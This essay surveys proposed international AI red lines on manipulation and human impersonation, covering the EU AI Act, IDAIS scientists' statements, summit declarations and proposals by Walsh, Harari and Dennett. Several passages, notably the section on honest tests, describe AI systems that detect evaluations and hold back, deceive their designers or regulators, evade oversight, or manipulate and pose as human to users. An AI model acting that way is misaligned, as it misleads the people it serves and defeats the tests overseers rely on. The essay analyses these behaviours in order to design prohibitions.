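# Manipulation and human impersonation in proposed international AI red lines

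## What a red line is, and three ways to write one

An AI red line is a prohibition that its proposers intend to hold under all circumstances. It can apply to what an AI system does or to what people do with one. Since 2023, scientists, campaigners and governments have drawn up lists of red lines in the hope that states will agree on them. Typical entries prohibit AI from helping with weapons of mass destruction or copying itself without permission. Some lists also address two concerns about ordinary conversation, AI that manipulates people and AI that passes itself off as human. A clause on either can ban people from using AI in this way, ban AI systems from acting in this way, or ban systems that are able to. The choice makes a good deal of difference to how much protection the clause gives, because each version covers different people and cases.

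*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of a red line to the arms control treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, which treat some risks as intolerable and so forbid them outright. Most regulation of dangerous technology instead allows the activity and requires somebody to manage the risk. The EU's AI Act bans practices in its "unacceptable risk" tier. California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and to publish what they are doing about them. The paper sees both laws as part of one movement towards enforceable red lines, but the Californian law fits that description less well, because a developer that has assessed and mitigated the risks and published its measures has met those duties and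 may carry on.

A red line also differs from a principle such as "AI should respect human autonomy", because nobody could say on a given day whether a company had broken the principle. According to *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, by Zeng, Guan and colleagues, principles and value alignment (the effort to give AI systems human values) describe how a well-functioning system should act, as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics do. Red lines are instead based on distrust of the system and have to hold even when its internal workings fail. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, prefers red lines for a more practical reason. He told reporters in Hong Kong that general-purpose AI can go wrong in so many ways that nobody can easily write down what "safe" means, but people can write down some things they definitely do not want (Gu, 2025, *Behavioral red lines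 highlighted for AI safety*).

### Uses, behaviours and capabilities

Two short articles from 2025 distinguish unacceptable uses of AI from unacceptable behaviours by AI, and much of the later debate relies on this distinction. Russell and eight co-authors draw it in *AI red lines*, published by the World Economic Forum in March. Restrictions on how people may use AI video surveillance, such as those in the EU's AI Act, concern use. A rule that an AI agent must not spy through a webcam, even to help with a legitimate request, concerns behaviour. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, published in September on OECD.AI, an AI policy site, makes the same distinction and explains more of its consequences.

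A use prohibition binds the people and organisations that deploy an AI system or give it instructions. The system may be able to do the forbidden thing, and the breach happens when somebody has it done. Proof comes from ordinary evidence about human conduct, such as logs, messages or a victim's testimony. Enforcement therefore tends to come afterwards, through penalties, and depends on someone noticing the breach, which is a real weakness. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) reviewed laws, bills and guidance outside the United States and China and found 127 prohibitions of various kinds, 56 percent of which do not indicate who would detect a breach.

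A behaviour prohibition bans an AI system from doing something, but the duty to comply falls on the developer because a machine cannot be fined. A breach occurs when the system does the forbidden thing, regardless of who asked for it or whether anyone did. The developer should prove before release that the system will comply. In the World Economic Forum article, Russell and colleagues suggest doing this with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe for a given purpose in a given setting, and they call formal mathematical proof the gold standard. They also allow for penalties after the fact, depending on how severe the harm is and how feasible prevention is.

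The OECD.AI article is stricter and puts the whole burden of proof on the developer. It takes nuclear power as its model, where an operator must demonstrate a very low probability of failure before switching on a plant, even if no one yet knows how to build one that safe. The article acknowledges that developers of today's large language models probably could not prove that their systems will stay within a given line. The models are opaque, and they learn by imitating people, who do many things a red line might forbid. Users also search deliberately for "jailbreaks", prompts that get round the safeguards, so a low average error rate proves little. Applied literally, this standard would keep every current chatbot off the market. Many people might accept that result for a rule against helping to build bioweapons, but fewer would probably accept it for a rule against a chatbot claiming to have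 eaten lunch.

The third form is the capability threshold, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines as a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a model needs additional safety measures. It also binds the developer, but the breach comes earlier, when the developer builds or releases a system whose measured ability reaches that level and does not meet the attached conditions. A test result proves the breach, even if the system has never done anything wrong.

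Strictly speaking, many capability thresholds are not red lines, since a developer may cross them once the right safeguards are in place. Only a threshold that bars building or release outright fits the definition. But the term has also been used more loosely. Anthropic's safety policy once referred to "red line" capabilities, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and *AI red lines a research agenda*, written at the French Center for AI Safety, counts company thresholds as red lines that the industry has already proposed for itself.

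Neither of the two 2025 articles treats capability as a separate category, and the OECD.AI article mixes it with behaviour. Under behaviours, it calls for systems that are "unable" to conduct public surveillance and, a few lines later, for systems that refuse to help with biological weapons. These are different demands, because a system that could help with biological weapons but always refuses would satisfy a rule on behaviour and break a rule on capability. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign launched in September 2025 for an international agreement, explicitly combines the two by describing behaviours as "what the AI systems can do". The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), a report on an expert meeting in London, lists use cases, behaviours and capabilities separately.

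Schwab and colleagues raise a different objection to the two-part scheme. Legislatures overwhelmingly regulate the conduct of people and companies, so if the only categories are use and behaviour, nearly every law counts as a restriction on use. They instead sort prohibitions by target, and count 90 aimed at a use, 24 at a capability and 13 at a harmful outcome. None of the 127 sets a level of ability at which it takes effect. They are right that the law can only command people and companies, but it still matters which ones it commands and when. A duty on a developer to show before release that a system will never do something is very different from a penalty for the customer who made it do so.

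Each form has to be precise enough that people can tell when someone has broken it. According to the OECD.AI article, drafters should mark one boundary where conduct is clearly acceptable and another where it is clearly not, then work through cases until the grey area between them is negligible. This works well for self-replication, which consists of identifiable actions, but badly for "power-seeking". One of the article's puzzles is whether responding persuasively to a prompt would count as power-seeking. A researcher quoted in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also observed that the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it matches the abstract risk behind it. That remark was about AI systems improving themselves, but it applies at least as strongly to manipulation.

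### Persuasion, manipulation and impersonation

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication, fairly or unfairly. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) treat manipulation as persuasion that deliberately bypasses a person's reasoning by exploiting biases or misrepresenting facts. A car dealer can persuade a customer by listing a car's true running costs, but inventing a rival buyer is manipulation. It is also deception, the kind of manipulation that works by causing false beliefs. Coercion is different because it removes options. Manipulation is often covert, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) points out that the most effective kinds leave people unaware of how their judgement was shaped. Manipulation also does not require propaganda. The *International AI Safety Report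 2026* (2026) describes attention shifting from misleading content broadcast at scale to sycophancy, meaning flattery and easy agreement, and emotional exploitation.

Definitions differ on whether manipulation must do damage to count. The EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues consider the attempt itself a harm because it fails to respect the person's ability to decide. So they measure both how often a model uses manipulative techniques (propensity) and how far people change their beliefs or actions after talking to it (efficacy). Across studies with 10,101 participants, propensity did not consistently predict efficacy.

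That result matters for the choice between forms. Propensity is evidence about behaviour, while efficacy is closer to evidence about capability, although its measure also picks up honest persuasion. A model could therefore comply with a ban on manipulative behaviour and still exceed a threshold for persuasive ability, or the reverse. "Superhuman persuasion", a phrase in several proposals, means persuasive ability above that of expert human persuaders, whether or not the methods are fair. Proof is difficult on either measure because researchers cannot ethically inflict real harm on their subjects and must use mild substitutes.

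Human impersonation means an AI system leading someone to believe that they are dealing with a human. This includes both cloning a particular person's voice, which wrongs that person as well as whoever is fooled, and a chatbot hiding that it is a machine without imitating anyone in particular, which disclosure would fix. The World Economic Forum article treats "No impersonating a human" as a duty to disclose non-human identity, puts deepfakes of real people under defamation, and has no separate entry for manipulation. Russell and colleagues admit that several of their nine examples, including defamation, are hard to define, but they do not say this about impersonation.

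In a list of red lines, "deception" may refer to an AI system misleading its developers or regulators about what it can do or is likely to do, rather than misleading the public. The Future Society classes this as loss of control, meaning a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop a system, and puts manipulation of the public in a separate domain with children's safety. Keeping them apart makes sense because a model that performs differently when it detects a test undermines the evidence on which behaviour prohibitions and capability thresholds both depend, even if it never misleads its users.

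### One rule on impersonation, three versions

The OECD.AI article treats impersonation as both a use prohibition and a behaviour prohibition, though the subject shifts slightly from imitating someone to hiding that the system is a machine. The use prohibition bars people from directing a system to impersonate someone, however well it can mimic a voice, a face or a style of writing. The behaviour prohibition bars the system from ever presenting itself as human, so it may not claim to be a real person or suggest that it has a physical presence, even on instruction.

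A capability version, which the article does not include, would bar the release of any system able to pass as human. The closest rule in the survey by Schwab and colleagues is a United Arab Emirates guideline that requires notifying people when a system can convincingly impersonate a human, but release remains lawful. The three versions apply to the same five cases as follows.

| Case | Use: nobody may direct a system to impersonate someone | Behaviour: the system must never present itself as human | Capability: nobody may release a system able to pass as human |
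|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster has a voice tool imitate a company's finance chief | Catches the fraudster | Probably catches the developer | Catches the developer if the tool fools listeners in tests |
| An app operator tells a companion chatbot to say it is a woman in Lyon | Doubtful, since the woman does not exist | Catches the developer | Catches the developer if the model passes as human in tests |
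| A help-desk bot, unprompted, tells a customer it is sitting at its desk | Misses: nobody directed it | Catches the developer | Catches the developer only if the bot passes as human in tests |
| A clumsy bot convinces one confused person that it is human | Catches an operator who directed it to imitate someone | Catches the developer if the bot presented itself as human | Misses: the bot fails the test |
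| A fluent assistant always states that it is an AI | Allows it | Allows it | Catches the developer |

The first row says "probably" because the behaviour version refers to misleading users. In a telephone fraud, the user is the fraudster, who knows what the tool is, and the victim is a third party. The ban on claiming to be a real person may cover that victim, but a careful drafter would name everyone who hears or reads the output. That ban is arguably too broad for role-play. Someone who asks a chatbot to play a human detective isn't deceived, but a system that may never claim to be a real person, even when asked, would arguably have to refuse.

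The last row shows the main problem with the capability version, which is that it would restrict the same fluency that makes an assistant or a language tutor useful. It would also have applied long ago. Zeng and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, passed an interactive Turing test, which measures whether people can tell a machine from a human in conversation. *AI red lines a research agenda* notes that OpenAI hesitated to publish GPT-2 in 2019, and that in hindsight a ban on models at the level of its successor, GPT-3, would probably have been a mistake. Somebody would also have to design the test by deciding whom the system must fool, for how long and how often. The confused person in the fourth row shows that an average over alert judges can miss the people most at risk.

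Still, the capability version covers a situation that the others handle poorly. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and a stranger retrains it to stop disclosing that it is a machine. The use version applies to the stranger only if he directs the model to impersonate someone, and it can be enforced only if the authorities can find him. The behaviour version applies to the developer only if it requires safeguards that survive retraining. The capability version would have prevented the retraining by barring the model's release, but it would also have blocked every legitimate product built on the model.

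## Earlier bans on manipulative AI and on machines posing as people, 2016 to 2024

Rules against machines that pose as people are older than the campaigns for AI red lines. In 2016 the AI researcher Toby Walsh proposed a "Turing Red Flag" law. He named it after Alan Turing and a British act of 1865 that required someone to walk in front of every motor vehicle with a red flag. Walsh's law would require designers to build autonomous systems that people are unlikely to mistake for anything else, and it would require each system to identify itself at the start of any interaction. Systems would have to identify themselves even to other machines, so a car dealer's bot could not pose as a human to a customer's negotiating bot.

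This is effectively a behaviour prohibition, and it resembles the one on impersonation in *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, published nine years later. But Walsh was mostly concerned with practical harms. He had self-driving cars in mind as much as chatbots, and suggested special plates or a flashing magenta light so that other drivers would know what to expect. An AI might also trick people by imitating someone they trust, or people might become attached to it. Walsh thought small children and people with dementia were especially easy to fool.

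He offered his wording as a summary of what a law should achieve, and left the definition of "autonomous system" for later. He also conceded that the law would have drawbacks, since an AI that pretends to be human might make interactive fiction better and perhaps be a better companion for an elderly person. He thought society might well repeal the law once AI was commonplace, much as Britain dropped the red flag in 1896. Because he was ready to see it lapse, his proposal was not quite a red line in the later sense.

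### Fake people and fake money

In spring 2023, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, an essay that also ran in The Economist, that democracy is a conversation and that machines fluent in human language could ruin it. He asks readers to imagine a long online argument about abortion with what seems to be a fellow citizen. If the other party is a bot, trying to change its mind is pointless, while the bot can refine its messages until they work. Bots could also form what feel like intimate relationships with millions of people and use them to promote products or politicians. The first regulation Harari would introduce is a requirement that AI disclose that it is AI.

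Disclosure suits the first half of the argument much better than the second, because it prevents mistakes about identity but leaves much of AI's influence untouched. Harari's evidence for the pull of fake intimacy is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who lost his job after publicly claiming that the company's chatbot LaMDA had become sentient. But Lemoine was working on LaMDA and knew it was a chatbot, so he would have learned nothing from a label. Harari also expects people to rely on a single AI adviser as an all-knowing oracle, which they could do knowing it is an AI.

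By July Harari wanted prison sentences for anyone who fakes people and for platforms that let fake people in without taking effective countermeasures. Mollman (2023), in *Tech execs should face '20 years in jail' for letting A.I. bots*, reported a speech at a UN summit in Geneva in which Harari compared fake people with fake money. Governments have strict laws against counterfeiting because a financial system cannot work if nobody trusts the currency, and Harari expected a free society to fail in the same way if nobody could tell who was real. Making the bots would remain legal, and Harari said an AI doctor could be very helpful, provided that patients know it is not human. In the terms used here, this is a use prohibition with an unusually heavy penalty and a duty on the host as well as the user.

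The philosopher Daniel Dennett had used the same comparison in The Atlantic in May. *Counterfeit digital persons* (Schliesser, 2023) described his essay as amplifying Harari's concerns. Dennett went further and wanted to outlaw both creating "counterfeit people" and "passing along" the counterfeits, according to Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* (2023). One harm he named was a loss of trust, which would do damage even if people learned to spot the fakes. He also feared for democracy, which depends on the informed consent of the governed. Counterfeit people, he argued, would play on citizens' fears and anxieties to talk them into policies that left them open to yet more manipulation.

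Dennett also based his enforcement plan on banknotes. Most of the world's currencies carry a pattern, the EURion constellation, that protects them against copying. Dennett wanted AI developers to put a similar watermark in their output, and makers of phones, computers and televisions to install software that detects it and warns the user. Anyone who disabled the watermark would face "horrific penalties", and developers would be liable for misuse of their products. An AI that reliably carries the mark is hardly a counterfeit, so the ban on creation would presumably still let developers build fluent, humanlike systems if they were marked.

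Readers of Daily Nous objected that Dennett had undercut his own argument. His best-known idea in the philosophy of mind is that a system has beliefs to the extent that treating it as a believer helps predict its behavior, and by that standard a good chatbot might have some. The objection fails because, as other readers replied, an AI could have beliefs and still not be human, so a ban on impersonation does not depend on whether the AI has beliefs.

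### The EU's ban on manipulation, element by element

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, was the first law anywhere to draw red lines for AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* (2026). Its first two prohibitions concern manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of particular groups. Both apply only if the system distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets each element. An authority must establish all of them and a plausible causal link between the technique and the harm.

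Subliminal techniques work outside people's awareness, for example through images shown too briefly to notice. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. Purposefully manipulative techniques are designed, or "objectively aim", to influence people in ways that undermine their free choice, such as background sound that makes a user anxious. Despite the word "purposefully", nobody has to intend the manipulation. On the European Commission's reading, the ban also covers a system that picked up manipulative behaviour from its training data, or learned it because human judges rated it highly.

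That is a generous reading of "purposefully", and the Court of Justice, which has the final say, may not accept it. The Commission itself wants the prohibitions read narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines. It exempts "merely incidental" manipulation if the provider took suitable precautions. It would also usually excuse a chatbot's unintended falsehoods if the provider had warned users and kept the system out of sensitive settings such as elections.

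Impersonation counts here as one kind of deceptive technique. The Commission's example is a chatbot that imitates the voice of a friend or relative to run a scam. Its next example is a system that learns to recognise when it is being evaluated and suspends its bad behaviour until the evaluation ends. Later lists of red lines treat this kind of deception of overseers separately, and it fits the clause awkwardly. The system would presumably distort the evaluator's decision, while the harm would fall on whoever used the system afterwards. The clause allows for this because it counts harm to "another person".

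The second element is distortion of behaviour. The technique must aim to reduce people's ability to make an informed decision, or have that effect, substantially enough that they decide something they otherwise would not have. The ban does not cover lawful persuasion. The European Commission takes the standard of proof from EU consumer law, under which an authority must show only that the practice was likely to affect an average consumer, not that anybody actually behaved differently. For AI, the benchmark is the average member of the group that the system affects. Where manipulation is tailored to one person, the authority may consider how it would affect that person, which helps confused users who are deceived by a clumsy bot.

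Significant harm is the hardest element to meet. It can be physical, psychological or financial, and the Commission weighs its severity, scale, duration and reversibility, and how vulnerable the victims are. Bruises would not normally count as significant harm. A companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and so contributes to suicidal behaviour could cause it. Broader damage to society counts mainly as a factor that may compound harm to persons and groups. Article 5 is therefore poorly suited to the harm that most worried Harari and Dennett, the public's loss of trust in its own conversations. For example, thousands of undisclosed bots might shift an election without causing any individual voter an injury that an authority could identify.

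The vulnerability clause, Article 5(1)(b), drops the requirement to show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision, because the people it protects may already find such decisions harder. An authority must show that the system exploited a weakness due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The guidelines' examples include a toy that rewards children with praise for climbing furniture or handling sharp objects, and software that aims predatory loans at people in poor postcodes. Loneliness does not count as such a weakness, because anyone may suffer from it. This is a striking gap given how companion chatbots work, although the Commission notes that Article 5(1)(a) may still cover a system that exploits lonely people.

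Both clauses apply to providers, who develop systems and put them on the market, and to deployers, who use them in a professional capacity. Someone using AI for personal purposes is not a deployer, but a fraudster cannot claim this exemption because the European Commission does not regard crime as a purely personal activity. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exemption matters more to anyone who hopes to turn the Act into an international red line, because an army that built a system solely to manipulate a foreign population would fall outside the Act.

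The prohibitions have applied since February 2025, and national authorities have been able to enforce them since that August. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In early 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any action under the prohibitions. An amending regulation that came into force in July 2026 added two more to Article 5. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes them as bans on AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including "nudifier" apps, and on systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The first concerns a kind of deepfake, but it protects the person in the picture and applies even if no viewer is fooled.

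### The duty to disclose

Most of what Harari asked for is instead in Article 50 of the Act. Providers must design systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. Providers must also make synthetic content detectable, and deployers must label deepfakes and some AI-written texts on matters of public interest. These duties apply without proof of manipulation, distortion or harm. The European Commission says the ban in Article 5(1)(a) has "a much more limited scope" than these duties.

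If the provider of the help-desk bot that tells a customer it is sitting at its desk did not design it to reveal that it is an AI, the provider has a problem under Article 50. Article 5 would almost certainly not apply, since a customer who gets a refund from a machine has suffered no significant harm. Disclosure does not rule out a breach of Article 5, however. The Commission accepts that a deceptive system may still distort people's choices after they have read the notice, in which case the ban can apply if the remaining conditions hold. A companion chatbot that admits to being an AI and then manipulates its user into handing over their savings could therefore satisfy Article 50 and still be banned under Article 5.

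So the Act treats posing as human mainly as a failure of transparency, and bans it only when it comes with serious harm. Later red-line proposals that ban undisclosed impersonation outright turn the disclosure duty in Article 50 into a prohibition like those in Article 5.

The disclosure duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The July amendments gave generative systems already on the market until 2 December to meet the duty to mark synthetic content. The delay did not cover chatbots' duty to disclose that they are AI, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

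### What later campaigns took from other international texts

Campaigners for red lines also cite three international documents, mostly to support red lines on subjects other than manipulation and impersonation. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which all 193 member states adopted, for its call to prohibit social scoring and mass surveillance. It cites the Universal Guidelines for AI, a 2018 civil-society text, for the obligation to shut down a system that people can no longer control. It also lists the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, as the first binding treaty on AI, with a general requirement that AI be compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

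The campaign does not use any of the three as a precedent on manipulation or impersonation. For several of its sample red lines, it lists who has already agreed to them, such as UNESCO members on mass surveillance or Chinese and American scientists on self-replication, but it lists no one for human impersonation or superhuman persuasion. The clearest precedent on manipulation is the AI Act. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* cites the Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models as sources of red lines on uses of AI. The closest precedents on impersonation are the Act's Article 50 and the proposals of Walsh, Harari and Dennett.

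All of these rules apply to someone who designs, sells, runs or hosts a system, and none of them sets a level of persuasive ability above which a system becomes unlawful. The European Commission comes closest to setting one in its example of a well-being chatbot that pushes some users into dangerous exercise. The chatbot is unlawful if it can distort users' behaviour in seriously harmful ways and the provider has not taken appropriate steps to prevent this. A provider that takes those steps may keep the chatbot on the market, however persuasive it is.

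## Scientists' statements and summit pledges, 2023 to 2025

The EU wrote its ban on manipulation to protect people whom an AI system might harm. During the same years, scientists and governments drew up a series of international statements on advanced AI, several of which mention deception. These mentions often refer to AI deceiving the engineers or officials who check whether it is safe, rather than voters or customers. The red lines that scientists signed in Beijing in March 2024 do not prohibit manipulating the public or posing as a human, and the governments' statements do not prohibit any AI behavior.

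### A call for red lines at Ditchley

The Beijing list came out of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading AI scientists from China, the West and elsewhere. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have both won computing's highest honour, the Turing Award, convened the first meeting with Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. It took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park.

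Their joint statement appears in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a press release from Russell's research centre at Berkeley. The scientists worried about people misusing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) and about systems escaping human control. Misinformation is the only specific harm they said AI was already causing. They thought frontier systems might "soon" help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction, and they saw loss of control as a more distant risk.

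They also called for red lines, without listing any. Operators would have to immediately terminate any system that crossed one, along with every copy. Developers would have to convince regulators that their systems would not cross the lines, both before release and, for the most advanced models, during training. The Chinese version is a little firmer because it makes this a condition of regulatory approval. Russell was blunter still in the press release, saying that developers who cannot demonstrate safety "cannot build or deploy their systems".

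Such a drastic remedy makes a red line on misinformation hard to adopt. If frontier systems already produced convincing misinformation, as the scientists believed, a rule against it would have meant shutting all of them down. When the scientists wrote a list of red lines five months later, they did not include misinformation. They did not give this difficulty as a reason, and it may not have occurred to them.

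### Beijing's five red lines

Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, took part in the second dialogue, held in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five prohibitions, which mix two of the three forms a red line can take.

| Red line | What no AI system should do or be able to do | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Be able to copy or improve itself, or create systems of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and assistance | Capability |
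| Power seeking | Take actions that unduly increase its power and influence | Behaviour |
| Assisting weapon development | Substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons convention | Behaviour, judged by its effect on the people it helps |
| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out cyberattacks autonomously that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | Capability |
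| Deception | Be able to make its designers or regulators consistently misjudge how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines | Capability |

All five red lines apply to AI systems rather than to how people use them. Someone who tells an AI system to attack a bank's network may well be committing a crime, but the Beijing rule concerns whether the system could carry out the attack on its own. The list is also stricter than most capability thresholds because the statement has no exception for systems with safeguards. The scientists wanted governments to register models and training runs above a certain size or ability. They also wanted a country's access to world markets to depend on an international audit of its AI rules, so that nobody could develop or deploy a system that crosses a red line.

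The deception clause covers only cases where an AI system misleads its "designers or regulators" about the danger it poses under the other four lines. A chatbot may comply even if it lies to all of its users, or to its own designers about whether it has finished a task. A chatbot that persuades thousands of voters that it is a neighbour who has changed her mind about a referendum does not break this clause if its developer and the regulator know what it can do.

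In another respect the wording is broad, because it mentions only causing a misunderstanding, not lying or intent. A model that has learned to do badly on safety tests would therefore count even if nothing inside it resembles a plan. The clause covers mistakes about what a system tends to do as well as what it could do. The word "consistently" presumably exempts an occasional misleading result that a second test would correct.

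The line on power seeking comes closest to covering mass persuasion, because it bars AI systems from unduly increasing their influence as well as their power. An AI that talked millions of people into giving it control of something important would surely cross it. But the line covers only influence that the AI gains for itself, so it leaves out bots that win votes for a political party. Even when an AI seeks influence for itself, somebody would have to decide how much is undue. The OECD.AI article later had the same difficulty with "power-seeking".

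The deception clause also circulated in a looser form. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' press release, describes it as a ban on developing systems that can "deceive their creators". Gardels used the same phrase in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published in Noema magazine. This version omits regulators and the connection with the other red lines. Without that connection, it appears to ban even trivial falsehoods told to an AI's creators, though still not falsehoods told to the public.

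### Why the other lines depend on honest tests

The Beijing scientists put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof that their systems will not cross the lines. For today's models that mostly means testing, and a test of whether a model can do something works only if the model tries. An evaluator might give a model the tools to copy itself onto another computer and tell it to do so. If the model fails, the evaluator concludes that it lacks the ability, but a model that recognised the test and failed on purpose would produce the same result. Such a model could appear unable to cross any of the other lines on the list while being able to cross all of them.

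So the clause is worth having even though misleading an engineer may harm nobody directly. It makes sense to protect regulators as well as designers, because under the scientists' scheme a developer has to convince somebody else that its system is safe. If only the designers had accurate information, the regulator would have to take their word for it.

The clause does not solve the problem, however, because evaluators have to test for deception too. A model that can fool them about its skill at cyberattacks might also fool them about its skill at deception. A mathematical proof would avoid this problem because it does not depend on the model's cooperation, but developers have no such proof for large language models. The scientists wanted the methods ready before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing the lines, and they asked developers and government funders to spend at least a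 third of their AI research budgets on safety.

Deceiving the public does not undermine testing in the same way. Researchers can measure how well a model persuades strangers by testing it on volunteers, and the results will be informative as long as the model isn't holding back. This difference is a good reason to give deception of overseers its own clause, but a weak reason to leave out deception of everyone else. It is also not obvious that deceiving the public is too minor to include. The list includes cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses, and an AI system that swung a national election by deceiving voters could do at least as much damage.

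### From Venice to Shanghai

The scientists described the Beijing list as "non-exhaustive" and promised to build on it at later dialogues. When they met again in Venice in September 2024, they focused on enforcing the existing red lines, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). The resulting IDAIS statement, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), contains no new red lines and no reference to manipulation, persuasion, misinformation or impersonation.

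Its main addition is a system of early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. A developer would need to do only limited testing on a model below these thresholds, but for a model above them it would need a safety case strong enough to convince the scientific community. States could require independent experts to approve that case before any further training or release. Each threshold would correspond to a particular red line, so a model's skill at persuasion would not have triggered the extra checks unless somebody first added a red line on persuasion.

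The Venice statement addresses the danger that overseers will believe something false, but here the likely source of the falsehood is a person rather than a model. Much of the text is about verifying what developers claim about their models and, eventually, what states claim about theirs. But a developer whose model has fooled it will pass the mistake on to the regulator in good faith, and auditing the developer's honesty will not reveal it. The scientists partly allowed for this by conceding that tests give only a coarse picture of a model, and they wanted monitoring to continue after release.

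Deception by AI itself became the main subject of the fourth dialogue, in Shanghai in July 2025. According to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the organisers' account of the series, the scientists presented examples and case studies of systems undermining their creators' efforts to keep them safe and under control. They held that some systems were already able and inclined to do this. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation whose chief executive signed the statement, thought that much of it echoed earlier ones. Its *Special Edition* (2025) noted, however, that the earlier statements had treated such risks as largely in the future.

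The signatories called for safety assurance from developers and research into systems that are safe by design. They also wanted verifiable global red lines on actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. They warned that future systems may "deceive humans and escape our control". "Humans" includes more people than designers and regulators, but "escape our control" suggests that the scientists were still thinking mainly of humans as the people in charge of AI.

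Also in Shanghai that month, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a partner in the dialogue, published a risk framework with Concordia AI that has separate red lines for strategic deception of overseers and for persuasion and manipulation of the public. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers list loss of control and large-scale social and political disruption as possible results of AI deception in United Nations University's *Scientific Advisory Board Brief on AI Deception*. The dialogues continued in London in 2026, as Tsinghua University reported in *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

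### Deceptive content at Bletchley

The governments were first concerned with deception of the public. At Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, days after the scientists published their Ditchley statement, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed on the declaration of the AI Safety Summit (2023). Two passages concern deception. In the first, the governments noted the potential for unforeseen risks from AI's ability to "manipulate content or generate deceptive content". In the second, they were especially concerned about frontier AI in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and where it might "amplify risks such as disinformation".

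The first passage describes AI manipulating content, such as a photograph or a recording, and only implies the people who see or hear the result. That description covers a faked video of a politician well enough, but it is a much poorer fit for a companion chatbot that exploits a lonely user without producing anything fake, or a help-desk bot that lets a customer assume it is human. The second passage treats disinformation as an existing problem that AI could make worse, and the people who spread it would presumably still be mainly to blame.

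The governments agreed to build a shared understanding of the risks and to develop policies in response, which could differ by country, but neither passage prohibits anything. They went no further on biotechnology or cybersecurity, so the lack of a ban does not show that they took disinformation less seriously.

In the declaration, the governments recognised that AI might cause "unintended issues of control", but they did not mention that a system might mislead the people who are supposed to control it. Four months later, the Beijing scientists devoted a red line to that possibility and left disinformation out.

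### Manipulation as a way of escaping oversight

South Korea and Britain chaired the next summit, the AI Seoul Summit, in May 2024. On the first day, leaders of ten countries and the EU issued the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). It does not address manipulation, deception or impersonation, and its closest passage is a general call to protect democratic values. On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU agreed on a longer text, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). China, which had joined the Bletchley Declaration, did not sign the ministerial statement.

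The word "manipulation" occurs twice in the ministers' statement. The first use refers to manipulation of an AI model. When assessing a model's risks, governments and companies may consider how well its safeguards withstand "malicious adversarial attacks and manipulation". For example, a user might trick a chatbot into giving instructions that it should refuse.

In the second mention of manipulation, the AI does the manipulating. The ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it had the "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", including through manipulation and deception, getting round safeguards, or replicating without explicit human approval. The wording on replication closely resembles that of the Beijing list from two months earlier, which the ministers did not cite.

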